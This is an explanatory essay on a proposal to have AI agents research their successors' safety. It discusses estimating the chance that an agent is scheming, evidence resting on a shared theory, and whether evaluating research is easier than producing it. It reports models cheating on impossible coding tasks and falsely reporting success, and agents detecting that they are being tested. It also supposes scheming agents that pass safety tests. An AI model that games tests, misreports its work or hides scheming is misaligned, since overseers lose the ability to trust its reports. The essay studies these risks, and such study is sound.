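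Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether their successors are safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Developers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely put the agent in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute reveals about the new agent.

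Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistaken assessment, since it could lead a company to release a dangerous agent before anyone discovers the error.

Training on reviewers' approval makes the errors systematic, as in RLHF, because it tends to leave the ones that reviewers overlook. Agents may also make errors that reviewers don't think to check for, because a human researcher is unlikely to make them. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to read, and may use concepts that people can't follow.

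This argument is about what is likely, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors reviewers miss. They cite tests of two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Testers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The figures therefore show that models produce misleading work, but not that it gets past careful reviewers.

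### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

Suppose, for example, that developers initially think there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. After ten passes, the probability that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

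Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would pass every test. A scheming agent then has about a 10% chance of passing all ten tests, and the probability that an agent that passes all ten is scheming is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the first estimate. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would barely reduce that probability, just as adding raters doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

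Splitting the assessment into parts doesn't solve this problem. In the usual form of debate, the parts are steps in a deduction, so if every step is correct, the conclusion is too. In a safety assessment, each part produces a probability, and someone has to know how the probabilities depend on one another. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal these dependencies. If two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the results match, any two of the three results are independent, but those two together determine the third. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an AI agent selected them, the developers would have to trust its selection.

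Some of the parts also remain fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new agent, and experts may disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research. They propose testing this with problems that experts can answer but other people can't, or with finished research that is too recent for the AI agent to know. They also propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

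### Is evaluation easier than generation?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Many puzzles are hard to solve, but their solutions are quick to check. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build themselves, and reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing one. If the same is true of safety research, people can leave the research to AI systems and judge the results.

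John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that verification isn't easier in general. The puzzles are a biased sample, because computer scientists define that class of problems by how easy the solutions are to check. Some other problems are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will. Wentworth has also argued that everyday products have many faults that their makers could have fixed but buyers never notice. On this view, people who can't do a task often can't tell whether someone else has done it well.

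Counterexamples are the best case for Leike. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a function, found with Claude Fable, that disproves the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how a function stretches space near each point. It held that if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never sends two points to the same place. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the function, which turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

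- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can check by hand that the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). At the first point, 1 + xy = 0, so the three output coordinates are 0, −1 + 3 = 2, and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. At the second, they are −16 + 16 = 0, 2, and 0. Routine algebra confirms that the Jacobian determinant is always −2. Mathematicians had discussed the conjecture since 1939, but Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* notes that the example was short enough for others to verify easily.

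Lean extends this advantage to claims that no single example can settle. The Riemann Hypothesis rules out infinitely many possible zeros, yet people could accept a proof of it after checking a short statement and running Lean, because mathematicians have already defined every term precisely. Nobody has a comparable definition of "this agent is not scheming", so researchers can't give a proof checker the right statement.

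Wentworth's objections are strongest for claims of this kind, where the evaluator has to establish that something is absent and has no short proof to check. Even a hundred honest answers can't show that an agent is safe, though one clear example of deception can show that it isn't. Critiques help the evaluator only with the flaws they name, so they can't establish that there are no others.

Even if Leike is right that judging research takes less effort than producing it, that may not be enough for safety. A reviewer may need only a day to judge a paper that took a year to write, and still miss an important mistake. Developers need to know how often reviewers accept bad work.

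Using AI models as judges doesn't yet remove the difficulty. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested models on pairs of machine learning experiment designs, each consisting of a design from a published paper and a copy with one added flaw. Claude Opus 5 chose the better design in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. When it scored each design separately, as a reviewer of a new proposal would have to, it gave the better one the higher score for only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to faulty pairs, since human reviewers' verdicts suggest that only about 86% of them are valid. But the models also tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, similar to how human raters respond to confident and detailed answers.
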